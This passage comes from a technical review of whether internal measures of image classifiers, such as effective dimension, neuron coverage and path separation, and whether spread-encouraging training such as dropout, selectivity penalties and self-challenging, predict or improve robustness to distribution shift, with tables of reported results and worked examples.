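| RegNet-X 1.6GF, first set | 11.35 | 77.0 | 88.3 | 40.4 | 91.9 |
| RegNet-X 1.6GF, second set | 9.19 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 23.0 | 92.4 |
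| WideResNet-50-2, first set | 9.19 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 27.6 | 92.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2, second set | 10.59 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 28.0 | 93.2 |
| ViT-H/14, first set | 9.89 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| ViT-H/14, second set | 8.32 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 55.2 | 96.7 |

Choosing by ImageNet accuracy can cause large losses. For RegNet-X, the second set gains 2.7 points on ImageNet but loses 17 on aircraft. But the markers were much less reliable for vision transformers, a newer design, than for convolutional networks. They were right in 12 of 27 comparisons for the transformers, including one of nine for ViT-H/14, and in 80 of 99 for the convolutional networks. The transformer pairs also differ from the others in that their first set comes from training only a linear readout for ImageNet and their second from retraining the entire network.

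The markers' success also depended on the new task. On flowers, they chose the better set for 13 of the 14 architectures, and the two sets tied on the remaining one. On pets, they were right for only four. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a network that specialises in ImageNet classes may already be able to distinguish pets. This suggests that a high dimension is most valuable when the new classes are unlike the familiar ones, and a developer may not know beforehand whether they are.

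Eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, and the second sets generally come from newer training recipes, with changes such as stronger augmentation and label smoothing (training the network to be slightly less than certain). Many of the pairs may therefore repeat the same comparison between old and new recipes instead of providing independent tests of dimension. Other markers and pairs of markers were right in 62% to 76% of their comparisons, and some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. Those at the lower end of that range did no better than a rule of preferring the less accurate network. Small differences between these percentages mean little because each marker's percentage comes from a different selection of models.

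The advantage also faded when Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on the flower and car pictures. Some of the first sets learned faster at the start, but both sets finished at similar accuracy. The markers are therefore most relevant to reusing a frozen network. The probe results also don't show how well the original readout would classify altered pictures of the old classes.

### Shifts that keep the same classes

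Chou and colleagues ran one test with the original readout. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images, and reported results for six corruption types: noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Accuracy on the uncorrupted test images was the strongest predictor of accuracy on the corrupted ones, though not in every case. The patterns in the geometric markers varied by corruption, and the link between compressed clouds and poor performance did not hold on these images.

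This is the most direct evidence so far against using dimension as a general predictor of robustness. One plausible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that a new class may depend on variation that CIFAR-10 labels never required, so discarding that variation can hurt performance. Fog, however, doesn't change the correct label of a cat image, and a network that ignores most differences among cats might also ignore some of the fog.

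Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, had more success on shifts that keep the same classes. They borrowed an idea from software testing, where untested code is more likely to contain a bug. They reasoned that a unit is likewise more likely to cause mistakes in states that the training images never produced.

They first define a unit's state as

s = σ(α × z × ∂K/∂z),

where z is the unit's activation and K measures how far the network's output is from giving every class the same probability. The derivative ∂K/∂z is the rate at which K changes with the activation, so the product reflects both how active the unit is and how much it influences a confident decision. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply it does so. Next, they divide this range into intervals and record how often the training pictures put the unit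 in each one. An interval gets a full score of 1 if its density reaches a chosen level r, and proportionally less if it does not. The unit's coverage is its average score over the intervals, and the network's coverage is the average over its units.

Suppose there are four intervals and r is 0.5. If 97% of training pictures put a unit in the first interval and 1% put it in each of the others, the density is 3.88 in the first interval and 0.04 in each of the others. The corresponding scores are 1 and 0.08, so coverage is 0.31. If 25% of the pictures put the unit in each interval, coverage is 1.

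Liu and colleagues tested whether coverage could rank networks on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks in which a network is trained on some kinds of picture, such as photographs, and tested on another, such as sketches. They report a positive correlation between coverage and accuracy under shift across architectures and datasets. Choosing models by coverage also yielded more robust ones than choosing by accuracy on held-out pictures of the familiar kinds. For one vision transformer, coverage's rank correlation with accuracy under shift was 11.61% better than that of held-out accuracy. The study tests prediction across models rather than describing a few networks, and it measures the accuracy of the original classifier. Computing coverage requires only the training pictures, without their labels.

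Coverage describes how evenly each unit uses its own range, not how evenly units share a decision, so it does not measure redundancy. Spreading a decision over copies of a unit can even lower it. Suppose z × ∂K/∂z runs from −4 to 4 for a unit and α is 1, so the unit's state runs from 0.02 to 0.98. If four copies replace the unit, each with a quarter of its outgoing weight, the derivative for each copy is a quarter as large. The product then runs from −1 to 1, and the state only from 0.27 to 0.73. The network gives the same answers, but its units cover less than half as much of the range. The positive results for coverage therefore do not support the idea that spreading decisions over more units protects them.

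Liu and colleagues also used coverage to flag individual pictures as unfamiliar. This differs from forecasting accuracy, because a network may correctly label a picture that looks unfamiliar or confidently mislabel one that does not. How well the flagging worked depended on the pictures. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the method ranked an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one about 93% of the time when the unfamiliar pictures were handwritten digits, but only 73% when they were photographs of places.

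### Which connections carry the decision

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to measuring how a network spreads a decision across its units. They multiply each activation by each of its outgoing weights. In the last layer, these products add up to the class totals, apart from any constant term. They then mark some products as significant paths and record, for each class, the share of pictures in which each path is significant.

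Their score for class separation is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two classes' sets of shares, which is 0 when the sets are identical. A path that is significant for 80% of cats and 20% of dogs contributes 0.83, while one with shares of 55% and 45% contributes 0.02. ImageNet-R is the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. The scores for three ImageNet architectures follow.

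| Network | Separation on ImageNet | Separation on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| InceptionV3, trained on shuffled labels | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| InceptionV3, trained on true labels | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, trained on true labels | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on true labels | 0.121 | 0.034 |

The score clearly distinguishes the InceptionV3 that learned real classes from the one that memorised shuffled labels. Khaitan and Banerjee tried three alternatives, based on average contributions, output probabilities and distances between activations, but none rose consistently with training. Separation fell under shift in all three properly trained networks. It also fell in a small AlexNet, from 0.282 on CIFAR-10 to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.116 on matching classes from Tiny ImageNet.

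These results do not test whether separation on familiar pictures predicts which network will do better after the shift, because Khaitan and Banerjee do not compare the scores with each network's accuracy on ImageNet-R. Three architectures would also be too few to establish a correlation. The order of the separation scores also changes, with InceptionV3 highest on ImageNet but behind the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R. Some of the change may come from comparing different classes, since ImageNet-R includes only 200 of the 1,000. The score of the untrained InceptionV3 more than tripled when the pictures changed, although that network had learned nothing that a shift could disrupt.

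Khaitan and Banerjee treat sparser paths as a better sign than denser ones, contrary to the idea that a spread-out decision is safer. In InceptionV3, training on true labels made significant paths sparser, and training on shuffled labels made them denser. Renditions also produced denser paths than photographs, an effect they illustrate with two classes, king penguins and cheeseburgers. In the AlexNet, however, the last layer became less sparse even with true labels, and in the layer before it, the network trained on shuffled labels was the sparsest. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that an intermediate level of sparsity may be best, but because this explanation fits both results, it needs to be tested on new networks.

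The paper's description of entropy, which measures how much the significant paths vary from picture to picture within a class, conflicts with its own figures. The text describes a marked decrease with training, but in the tables entropy increases from 0.043 to 0.299 for InceptionV3 and from 0.034 to 0.458 for the ResNet-50. The text also describes much higher entropy under shift. Entropy did rise for the ResNet-50 and the transformer, but it fell from 0.299 to 0.265 for InceptionV3. Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy can therefore serve as a warning sign yet.

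The definition of a significant path, as printed, also depends on the sign of a sum. A product is significant if its absolute size exceeds n times the sum of all n products entering the same unit. For example, if a unit's three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1, the sum is 3, the threshold is 9, and no path is significant. Reversing the signs makes the sum −3 and the threshold −9, so all three paths are significant, although the contributions are just as uneven. If the experiments used this formula, sparsity would partly reflect how many class totals are negative, not how many units determine the decision.

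### Similarity between layers

In *RedTest*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a score explicitly for redundancy, but it compares layers instead of units. For every pair of layers, they measure how closely the two agree about which pictures resemble each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then pass each value through a steep curve, which moves values well above a threshold to nearly 1 and values well below it to nearly 0, and add up the results.

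The score grows quickly with depth because it is a sum over pairs of layers. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet scored 141, a 110-layer one 708 and a 1,202-layer one 95,817. If every layer counts once, these networks have 1,540, 5,995 and 721,801 pairs, so the score per pair rises only from about 0.09 to 0.12 and then 0.13. The threshold also varies from model to model, which makes architectures even harder to compare.

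Lu and colleagues calculated the score for more than 35,000 networks, far more than any of the studies above. They used it to search for efficient designs and to decide which layers to remove. Using the score, they removed 45% of the weights from the 56-layer ResNet. After further training, the smaller network scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for the original. This is good evidence that some layers are unnecessary on ordinary data, but it does not establish ablation tolerance, because the further training could have repaired damage from the removal.

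The experiments in RedTest's main text do not support the correlation between redundancy and robustness that Bi and colleagues say it revealed. They measure accuracy, model size and speed only on ordinary, unshifted CIFAR and ImageNet images. Accuracy was nearly the same for the 56-layer and 110-layer networks despite a fivefold difference in their redundancy scores, and the 1,202-layer network had the lowest accuracy of the three. It is not yet known whether networks with less similar layers are more robust to shift, but the same models could help to answer this.

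### Rival predictors

The simplest alternative to an internal measure is ordinary accuracy. Once someone has fitted the line that Miller and colleagues describe, a developer can forecast a new network's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary accuracy alone. Fitting the line requires labelled shifted pictures and a collection of other networks, and for some shifts the line fits badly.

Agreement on the line, a method that Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires no labels on the shifted pictures. It counts how often the two networks in a pair give the same label. When accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted pictures. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of familiar pictures and 80% of shifted ones, and another pair on 94% and 86%. Without the rescaled axes that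 the method uses in practice, the line through these points has a slope of 1.5, so a network with 92% accuracy on familiar pictures should score about 83% on shifted ones. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy may not either.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues described the same year, needs only one network. Suppose the network is right on 90% of held-out familiar pictures. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those pictures fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the shifted pictures fall below 0.7, the forecast is 75% accuracy. The method assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy, which can be false when the network relies on a shortcut. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water around them may be just as confident when it mislabels a landbird at the seaside.

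Confidence is much less informative when it is measured without shifted pictures. In Chou and colleagues' study, a marker based on average confidence on familiar data had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.38 with probe accuracy for the five architectures in the first table. But the study measured transfer to new classes, which confidence methods are not designed to predict, so this result is little evidence of how well they do their usual task.

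Sharpness, like most of the internal measures, needs only labelled training data, but the evidence on flat minima already makes it a weak candidate. In 2021, Vedantam and colleagues tested a wider range of measures on networks trained in the standard way, using benchmarks with several kinds of picture. An established theory bounds error after a shift using the difference between the two datasets, but it did not tightly explain their results. Measures related to how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights, how uncertain its predictions are and how far apart the two sets of features are did better, although they lacked a comparable theory.

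The predictors differ in what they require and in what they can provide:

| Predictor | Familiar data | Shifted data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension and utility | Labelled | None | Ranking of networks |
| Neuron activation coverage | Unlabelled | None | Ranking of networks |
| Separation of significant paths | Labelled | None | Description, untested as a ranking |
| Similarity between layers | Unlabelled | None | Description, untested under shift |
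| Sharpness | Labelled | None | Ranking, often unreliable |
| Accuracy on the line | Labelled | Labelled, for other networks | Forecast of accuracy |
| Agreement on the line | Labelled | Unlabelled | Forecast of accuracy |
| Average thresholded confidence | Labelled | Unlabelled | Forecast of accuracy |

A developer can use the methods in the last three rows to estimate how many mistakes to expect, while an internal measure can at best show which of several networks is likely to make fewer. Internal measures need no shifted pictures, so they should be compared with ordinary accuracy alone. Chou and colleagues compared accuracy and effective dimension separately, but a regression using both would show how much dimension adds. For the networks in which accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with transfer, accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation, which left little for dimension to explain.

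## Does training a network to spread its decisions make it more robust?

A correlation between spread and robustness can come from the training recipe, so several groups have trained networks with and without a procedure that encourages spread and compared the results. Such an experiment can show that the procedure helps on shifted pictures, but it is weaker evidence that spread is the reason. Copying units without changing a network's answers increases spread but leaves robustness unchanged, so any procedure that improves accuracy under shift must have changed what the network computes. It may have averaged out disturbances over more units that use the same cues, or it may have added cues that networks with standard training make little use of.

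### What dropout penalises

Dropout is the best-known procedure of this kind, and linear regression shows why it encourages a network to spread its decisions. A linear model predicts a number as Σwⱼxⱼ, where each xⱼ is an input and each wⱼ is its weight. During training, dropout keeps each input with probability q and otherwise sets it to zero. It divides the inputs it keeps by q so that the average prediction stays the same. The prediction at one training step is then Σ(mⱼ/q)wⱼxⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if dropout keeps input j and 0 otherwise.

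The expected squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. The average here is the ordinary prediction, Σwⱼxⱼ. Since mⱼ has a variance of q(1 − q), mⱼ/q has a variance of q(1 − q)/q², or (1 − q)/q. The inputs drop out independently, so the variances of their contributions add up:

expected error = (y − Σwⱼxⱼ)² + [(1 − q)/q] × Σwⱼ²xⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary squared error when the correct value is y. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of each input's contribution.

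Suppose two inputs are identical, both have the value 1, and their weights must sum to 1 for the prediction to be correct. At q = 0.5 the factor (1 − q)/q is 1, so the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. Without dropout, both choices have the same error, so training doesn't favor either. With n identical inputs, equal weights give the lowest possible penalty, 1/n. Dropout also discourages the fragile kind of duplicate. The weights of 51 and −49 from the earlier example give a penalty of 5,002, while weights of 1 and 1 have the same sum and give a penalty of 2.

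The penalty depends on the size of each contribution, not on which cue it comes from. In the Waterbirds example, all 100 units contribute equally both in network A, which relies mainly on the background, and in network B, which relies mainly on the bird. For a given total, the penalty is lowest when contributions are equal, so neither network can reduce it further. Dropout in the last layer would therefore not push network A to rely more on the bird. This calculation takes the features as given, but in a deep network dropout may also affect which features the earlier layers learn.

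A theoretical result suggests a similar limit. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout training gives performance guarantees on new data that differ from the training data by multiplicative perturbations, meaning that each input is scaled by a random factor. Dropout is itself a perturbation of this kind, since it multiplies each input by either zero or a fixed factor. Showing a waterbird against a land background is a different kind of change, because it makes many inputs point to the wrong label together.

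### Copies up to the dropout rate

Morcos and colleagues proposed that a network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of what it has learned. Suppose a network memorises a fact about one training picture and stores it in three units. At a dropout rate of 10%, all three units are missing in only 0.1% of training steps, so a fourth copy would bring little benefit. The chance of losing all three copies rises to 12.5% if half the network's units are later removed, and to 51% if 80% are removed. Tolerance built this way should therefore run out soon after the share of units removed exceeds the dropout rate used in training.

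Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with either random or true labels, using the same dropout rates for both. When the fraction of units removed exceeded the training dropout rate, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on true labels held up much better. Dropout made memorisation harder, since the networks with random labels needed more passes through the data and fitted it less well at higher rates. But it did not stop them from depending heavily on the redundant copies they had.

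Networks trained on true labels tolerated ablation about equally well whatever their dropout rate. Tolerance depended more on whether the labels followed a pattern. Batch normalisation had a clearer effect than dropout, although it does not switch off any units. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more tolerant than those trained without it. Simulating the loss of units during training is therefore not necessary for increasing ablation tolerance, and may add little to it.

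On a harder task, the dropout rate mattered more. Prince, Fajardo and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, trained ten AlexNets on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in two fully connected layers. They kept all other training settings fixed and used no weight decay. They then zeroed random groups of units in the first of these layers, from none to 95% of the layer, and repeated each test with ten different groups.

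Without dropout, accuracy fell steadily as more units were removed. Tolerance to this removal improved with the dropout rate up to about 0.7, but networks trained at higher rates tolerated the loss of many units poorly. Accuracy with all units in place was highest at a lower dropout rate, 0.5, and the ten networks' accuracies were within ten percentage points of one another.

Prince and colleagues were looking for a balance between sparse codes, which pack in more information, and distributed codes, which repeat information across units. They measured this balance with PCA. If the variance along the i-th largest direction falls roughly as 1/i^α, a larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. At α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. Higher dropout rates went with a larger α and fewer silent units per picture,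 as expected if more units carried overlapping information. The network trained with a dropout rate of 0.7 also matched brain scans of eight people looking at 515 photographs better than the other networks did. Prince and colleagues suggest that human vision may strike a similar balance.

In the paper's title, "robustness" means robustness to missing units. All the accuracy tests used ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the experiment shows that dropout can produce ablation tolerance but not that this tolerance helps under shift. The experiment also used only one network per dropout rate, so the exact peak at 0.7 is uncertain. Chou and colleagues' results suggest there may even be a downside, because networks whose activations used fewer directions tended to transfer worse to new classes. However, they measured dimension within each class and in another layer, so it is unclear whether the AlexNets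 with more dropout would transfer worse.

### Penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos changed the spread of class information directly and tested the networks on corrupted pictures. As in their study of ordinary accuracy, they added a selectivity term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × S,

where S is the network's average class selectivity. This α is unrelated to the one for PCA. A negative value adds a penalty for selectivity and a positive value adds a reward.

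Before the experiment, either outcome seemed possible. Concentrating class information in a few units might leave a corruption fewer places to do damage. Alternatively, distributing it across many units might dilute the damage. The results favoured dilution. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C rose from 13.5% with no penalty to 17% with α at −2. Rewarding selectivity made no difference at first, and then lowered accuracy once α exceeded 1. Penalising it helped on most types of corruption in all the networks they tried:

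| Network and training pictures | Networks per setting | Corruption types with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 14 of 15 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 14 of 19 |

The scores on Tiny ImageNet-C are low partly because the task is hard. The benchmark also uses different ImageNet photographs from the ordinary Tiny ImageNet test, and Leavitt and Morcos point out that this could make their networks look less robust to corruption than they are.

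Penalising selectivity can also raise accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the gain on corrupted ones might only reflect better networks. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos divided each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. The advantage of low selectivity remained after the division, and it grew for the ResNet-20. The harm from high selectivity was less consistent and no longer appeared in the same way in the ResNet-18, perhaps because the most selective networks were already so inaccurate on clean pictures that they had little accuracy left to lose.

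This ratio is a rougher control than effective robustness. The counts also vary between versions of the work. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found gains on all 19 CIFAR-10 corruption types before dividing by clean accuracy and on 15 after. The later paper reports gains on only 14 types before the division. For the ResNet-18, the workshop paper reports gains on all 15 types before the division and on 12 after. The overall direction is the same in both versions, but the result for a particular corruption may not be reliable.

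Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether making a network more robust lowers its selectivity. They used AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted pictures and penalises it for giving inconsistent answers to them. AugMix lowered average selectivity about as much as an α of −0.1 or −0.2 did. They conclude that lower selectivity improves robustness to corruption and that greater robustness lowers selectivity. The experiment doesn't establish the second claim, because AugMix changes the training pictures as well as the network's robustness, and either change could have reduced selectivity.

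However, the penalty made networks less robust to adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos used one attack that changes the pixels in a single step and another that takes many small steps, each guided by the network's gradient. As the attacks grew stronger, the less selective networks lost more accuracy. Training on attacked pictures also raised selectivity, once Leavitt and Morcos excluded units that had stopped responding to any input.

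A network can seem resistant to attack merely because its gradient misleads the attacker. One study tested for this by computing attacks on networks trained without a selectivity term and using the resulting pictures on the other networks. Highly selective networks still did better against strong attacks, so misleading gradients do not fully explain their advantage.

Averaging partly explains why spreading a decision across many units protects against random disturbances but not against attacks. Random disturbances to the units mostly cancel, but an attacker can push all the units in the same direction.

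Leavitt and Morcos propose a further reason why the less selective networks did worse under attack. They measured how strongly each unit responds to a small change in the pixels and how much that response varies from picture to picture. Suppose one unit has sensitivities of 1, 1, 1 and 1 for four pictures, while another has 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both average 1, but an attacker can use the first unit on all four pictures and the second on only one. Units in low-selectivity networks were more like the first, so an attacker had more units to exploit on any given picture. The output of these networks was also more sensitive to small changes overall.

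This explanation is in some tension with the idea of dilution, because the less selective networks resisted corruption better even though small changes to the input moved their outputs more. Leavitt and Morcos also subtracted each layer's activations on clean pictures from its activations on altered ones and counted the directions in which the differences varied. Both corruptions and attacks produced changes in more directions when selectivity was low. This result is expected if a disturbance spreads across units, but it does not show that the spreading made the disturbance less harmful.

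Low selectivity cannot be the whole cause, because one can lower it without changing a network's answers. Suppose a layer has two units, one whose activation u is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and one whose activation v is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. Both have a selectivity of 1. Now replace them with units a = u + 0.5v and b = v + 0.5u. Each new unit averages 1 for one class and 0.5 for the other, so its selectivity is 0.33. If the readout recovers u as (a − 0.5b)/0.75 and v as (b − 0.5a)/0.75, every label stays the same on both clean and corrupted pictures.

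The penalty must therefore have worked by changing what the networks computed. It acted on the convolutional layers throughout training, so it may well have changed the features they learned. A unit that responds to fur on both cats and dogs is less selective than one that responds only to cats, and noise or blur may also affect it differently. Leavitt and Morcos did not include ablation curves or test which cues the networks used, so their experiment is evidence that the penalty improves corruption robustness, but it does not show that spreading decisions across more units was the mechanism.

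Their work also shows that two "distributed" networks can be organised differently. Lower selectivity went with activations that used more directions, in the early layers of the ResNet-18 and throughout the ResNet-20. In Prince and colleagues' AlexNets, more dropout went with fewer directions. Dropout therefore seems to have increased duplication, and penalising selectivity seems to have reduced it, at least in the layers that each group measured. A gain from penalising selectivity is thus poor evidence that adding copies would help.

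The benefit did not extend to ImageNet-A, either, a collection of unmodified photographs that people selected because networks mislabel them. Leavitt and Morcos tested 2,957 of these pictures from 74 classes and found similar accuracy at every level of the penalty or reward. A set made of known failures may leave little room for improvement, but the result fits a wider pattern that robustness to artificial corruption often fails to carry over to natural changes.

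### Very large dropout on pre-trained networks

A much higher dropout rate may do more than produce copies. In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) switched off 90% of the units in the penultimate layer while fine-tuning an existing network, which means training it further on a smaller set of pictures for a new task. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) had already used dropout in fine-tuning to reduce one pre-trained network's errors on MNIST from about 118 to 92, but it dropped only 50% of the hidden units and used ordinary test digits.

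Zhang and Bottou wanted networks to keep features that seem unnecessary on familiar pictures. Standard training keeps a feature only if it reduces the training error when all the other features are present, which they call being strongly relevant. A weakly relevant feature helps only when some of the others are missing. Suppose ten units carry a dominant cue. At a dropout rate of 50%, all ten are missing in about 0.1% of training steps, so the network almost never needs a second cue. At 90%, all ten are missing in about 35% of steps, and the network has to use something else.

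Even at 90% dropout, a network could still rely on the dominant cue by copying it across many units. If 100 units carried the cue, dropout would remove all of them in fewer than one training step in 30,000. Fine-tuning makes such copying less likely because it changes a pre-trained network's weights only modestly, so the network has less opportunity to build new copies and must draw more on the features it already has. Zhang and Bottou consider it practically impossible to train a sizeable network from scratch at such high dropout rates.

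They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet, on four collections from DomainBed. Each collection divides its pictures into four groups that share the same classes but differ in picture type or source. They trained on three groups and tested on the fourth, using each group as the test set in turn. For each split, they tried two learning rates with each of three strengths of weight decay, and selected the settings by accuracy on held-out pictures from the three training groups, without using any information from the fourth.

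They also tried combining the outputs of several fine-tuned networks and averaging the networks' weights. They tried each method with saved copies from a single training run and with networks from several runs. The table shows the percent accuracy on shifted pictures for standard fine-tuning, the best of these four alternatives, and 90% dropout.

| Network and collection | Standard | Best alternative | 90% dropout |
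|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VLCS | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, Office-Home | 71.4 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50, PACS | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50, TerraIncognita | 51.0 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Transformer, VLCS | 78.1 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| Transformer, Office-Home | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Transformer, PACS | 85.0 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Transformer, TerraIncognita | 44.4 | 45.1 | 45.8 |

VLCS combines four photograph collections; Office-Home contains images of household objects in several styles; PACS includes photographs, sketches, cartoons and art; and TerraIncognita has pictures from wildlife cameras at different locations. On average, dropout raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.0% and the transformer's from 70.5% to 71.4%. These gains are modest but fairly consistent, with dropout beating the best alternative in seven of the eight comparisons.

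The networks fine-tuned with large dropout were less accurate than the combined networks on familiar kinds of picture but more accurate after the shift, so better ordinary accuracy does not explain their advantage. This is stronger evidence of improved robustness than a rise in both accuracies would be. It also counts against averaging as the full explanation, because combining networks averages out their individual errors too. But all the fine-tuned networks began from the same pre-trained weights, so their errors may have had much in common.

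The most plausible explanation is that dropout spread the decision over features that pre-training had already produced, including some that standard fine-tuning would have left unused. At a rate of 90%, the penalty factor (1 − q)/q is 9, so dropout heavily penalizes a readout that relies on a few large contributions. If so, the effect resembles the Waterbirds results, in which a new readout recovered bird features that the original one had underused. Here dropout hid the dominant features at random, so the new data did not have to break a link between the cues.

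Spreading decisions across more units may therefore have contributed to the gain, but only because those units differed enough to help. Fine-tuning also updated the rest of the network, so some of the features may have changed. Freezing the earlier layers and training only a new readout with 90% dropout would help separate the two effects.

The quality of the pre-trained features matters a great deal in this setting. According to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch averages only 28.0% accuracy on five DomainBed collections, including the four that Zhang and Bottou used in their comparison. Dropout can spread a decision over useful features only if the network has them. Zhang and Bottou also found that fine-tuning was no longer a small adjustment on DomainNet, which has roughly 580,000 images and is much closer in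 size to ImageNet's training set than the other collections are. Their argument about reusing existing features is weaker in such cases.

A dropout rate of 90% is unlikely to suit every method and dataset. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025), which uses a different fine-tuning method from Zhang and Bottou's, lists best dropout rates of 0.8 for TerraIncognita, 0.5 for PACS, 0.3 for VLCS, 0.1 for DomainNet and 0 for Office-Home. Zhang and Bottou's results show a similar pattern at the extremes. Both of their networks gained most on TerraIncognita, and their transformer gained nothing on Office-Home.

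### Muting the dominant features

Random dropout hides the dominant cue only by chance. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, remove it deliberately with a method called Representation Self-Challenging. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the features in the last convolutional layer.
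2. Set the features with the largest gradients to zero.
3. Compute the loss from the remaining features and update the whole network.

In a ResNet-18, this layer has 512 feature maps, each with 49 positions. The method can mute whole feature maps or all the activations at selected positions. Huang and colleagues got their best results by using both, muting a third of the features for a third of the pictures in each batch. They trained on three of the four kinds of picture in PACS and tested on the remaining one. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on the remaining kind for different ways of choosing what to mute.

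| Features muted in training | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.96 | 73.93 | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| Random | 79.55 | 75.56 | 74.39 | 95.36 | 81.22 |
| Largest activations | 81.03 | 77.86 | 76.65 | 96.11 | 82.91 |
| Largest gradients | 83.43 | 80.31 | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |

Comparing two ways of muting features comes closest to separating the effect of spreading a decision from the effect of which features are muted. Random muting, which encourages a network to spread its decision, raised average accuracy by 1.28 points. Muting the features with the largest gradients raised it by 5.21 points. About three quarters of that gain therefore depended on which features the method muted, which suggests that spreading the decision is not enough by itself.

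The difference makes sense if random muting mainly encourages the network to copy the same cue across units. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 units carry copies of the dominant cue and have the largest gradients. Muting a random third of the layer leaves about 13 of them, enough to preserve the decision, whereas muting the third with the largest gradients removes all 20, so the network must learn to use another cue. But muting by gradient can fail when too many units carry the dominant cue. In network A, even if all 33 muted units responded to the background, the remaining 47 background units would still outnumber the 20 bird units.

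Huang and colleagues' theory does not show that tolerating ablation makes a network robust to distribution shift. In the theory, ξ bounds how much the loss changes when the dominant features are muted, so a network with a small ξ tolerates that ablation. In an experiment on PACS, the measured change in loss shrank steadily after the first pass through the data. The theory then uses ξ to bound the difference between two losses. As printed, these are the trained network's loss on familiar data and the loss of a different, ideal classifier on new data, but the argument needs the trained network's loss on new data. A network with enough redundant units that respond to the background could have a ξ near zero and still classify a waterbird on land as a landbird.

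The method also raised accuracy with other networks and datasets. A ResNet-50's average on PACS rose from 83.29% to 87.83%, and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet rose from 12.04% to 16.12% on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 also improved on standard ImageNet pictures, from 76.13% to 77.18%. So some of the benefit under shift may come from better training in general, although this gain of about one point seems small beside the gains on PACS.

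The PACS figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the settings for their final results by comparing ways of muting features on the kinds of picture left out of training. A developer without shifted pictures cannot do this. Huang and colleagues also gave the competing dropout methods their best settings, so the advantage over random muting is more trustworthy than the size of the total gain.

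*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) provides a stricter test because it selected models using held-out images from the training domains. With a ResNet-18 on PACS, self-challenging raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%, about half the improvement that Huang and colleagues had reported. When training already included an additional loss, self-challenging raised the best average only from 81.2% to 82.1%, so the two methods may partly achieve the same thing.

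Much of the improvement in both studies came from sketches. They contributed about half of the ResNet-18's total gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment and about four fifths in the stricter test, where accuracy on sketches rose from 68.6% to 77.0%. Sketches are the only images in PACS without colour. A plausible explanation is that the networks had relied partly on colour, and that muting dominant features made them rely more on shape. If so, the training would have changed the features themselves, as well as any effect it had on how evenly the networks used the old ones.

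Self-challenging, by contrast, had almost no room to improve accuracy on photographs. The standard ResNet-18 already reached 96.28% on them, and self-challenging lowered this slightly. Other training methods also differed little in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), where a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the rest of PACS with each of three objectives scored between 95.0% and 95.2% on photographs, which resemble the ImageNet pictures used in pre-training. When a shift leaves the dominant cues intact, making a network learn other cues can recover little accuracy.

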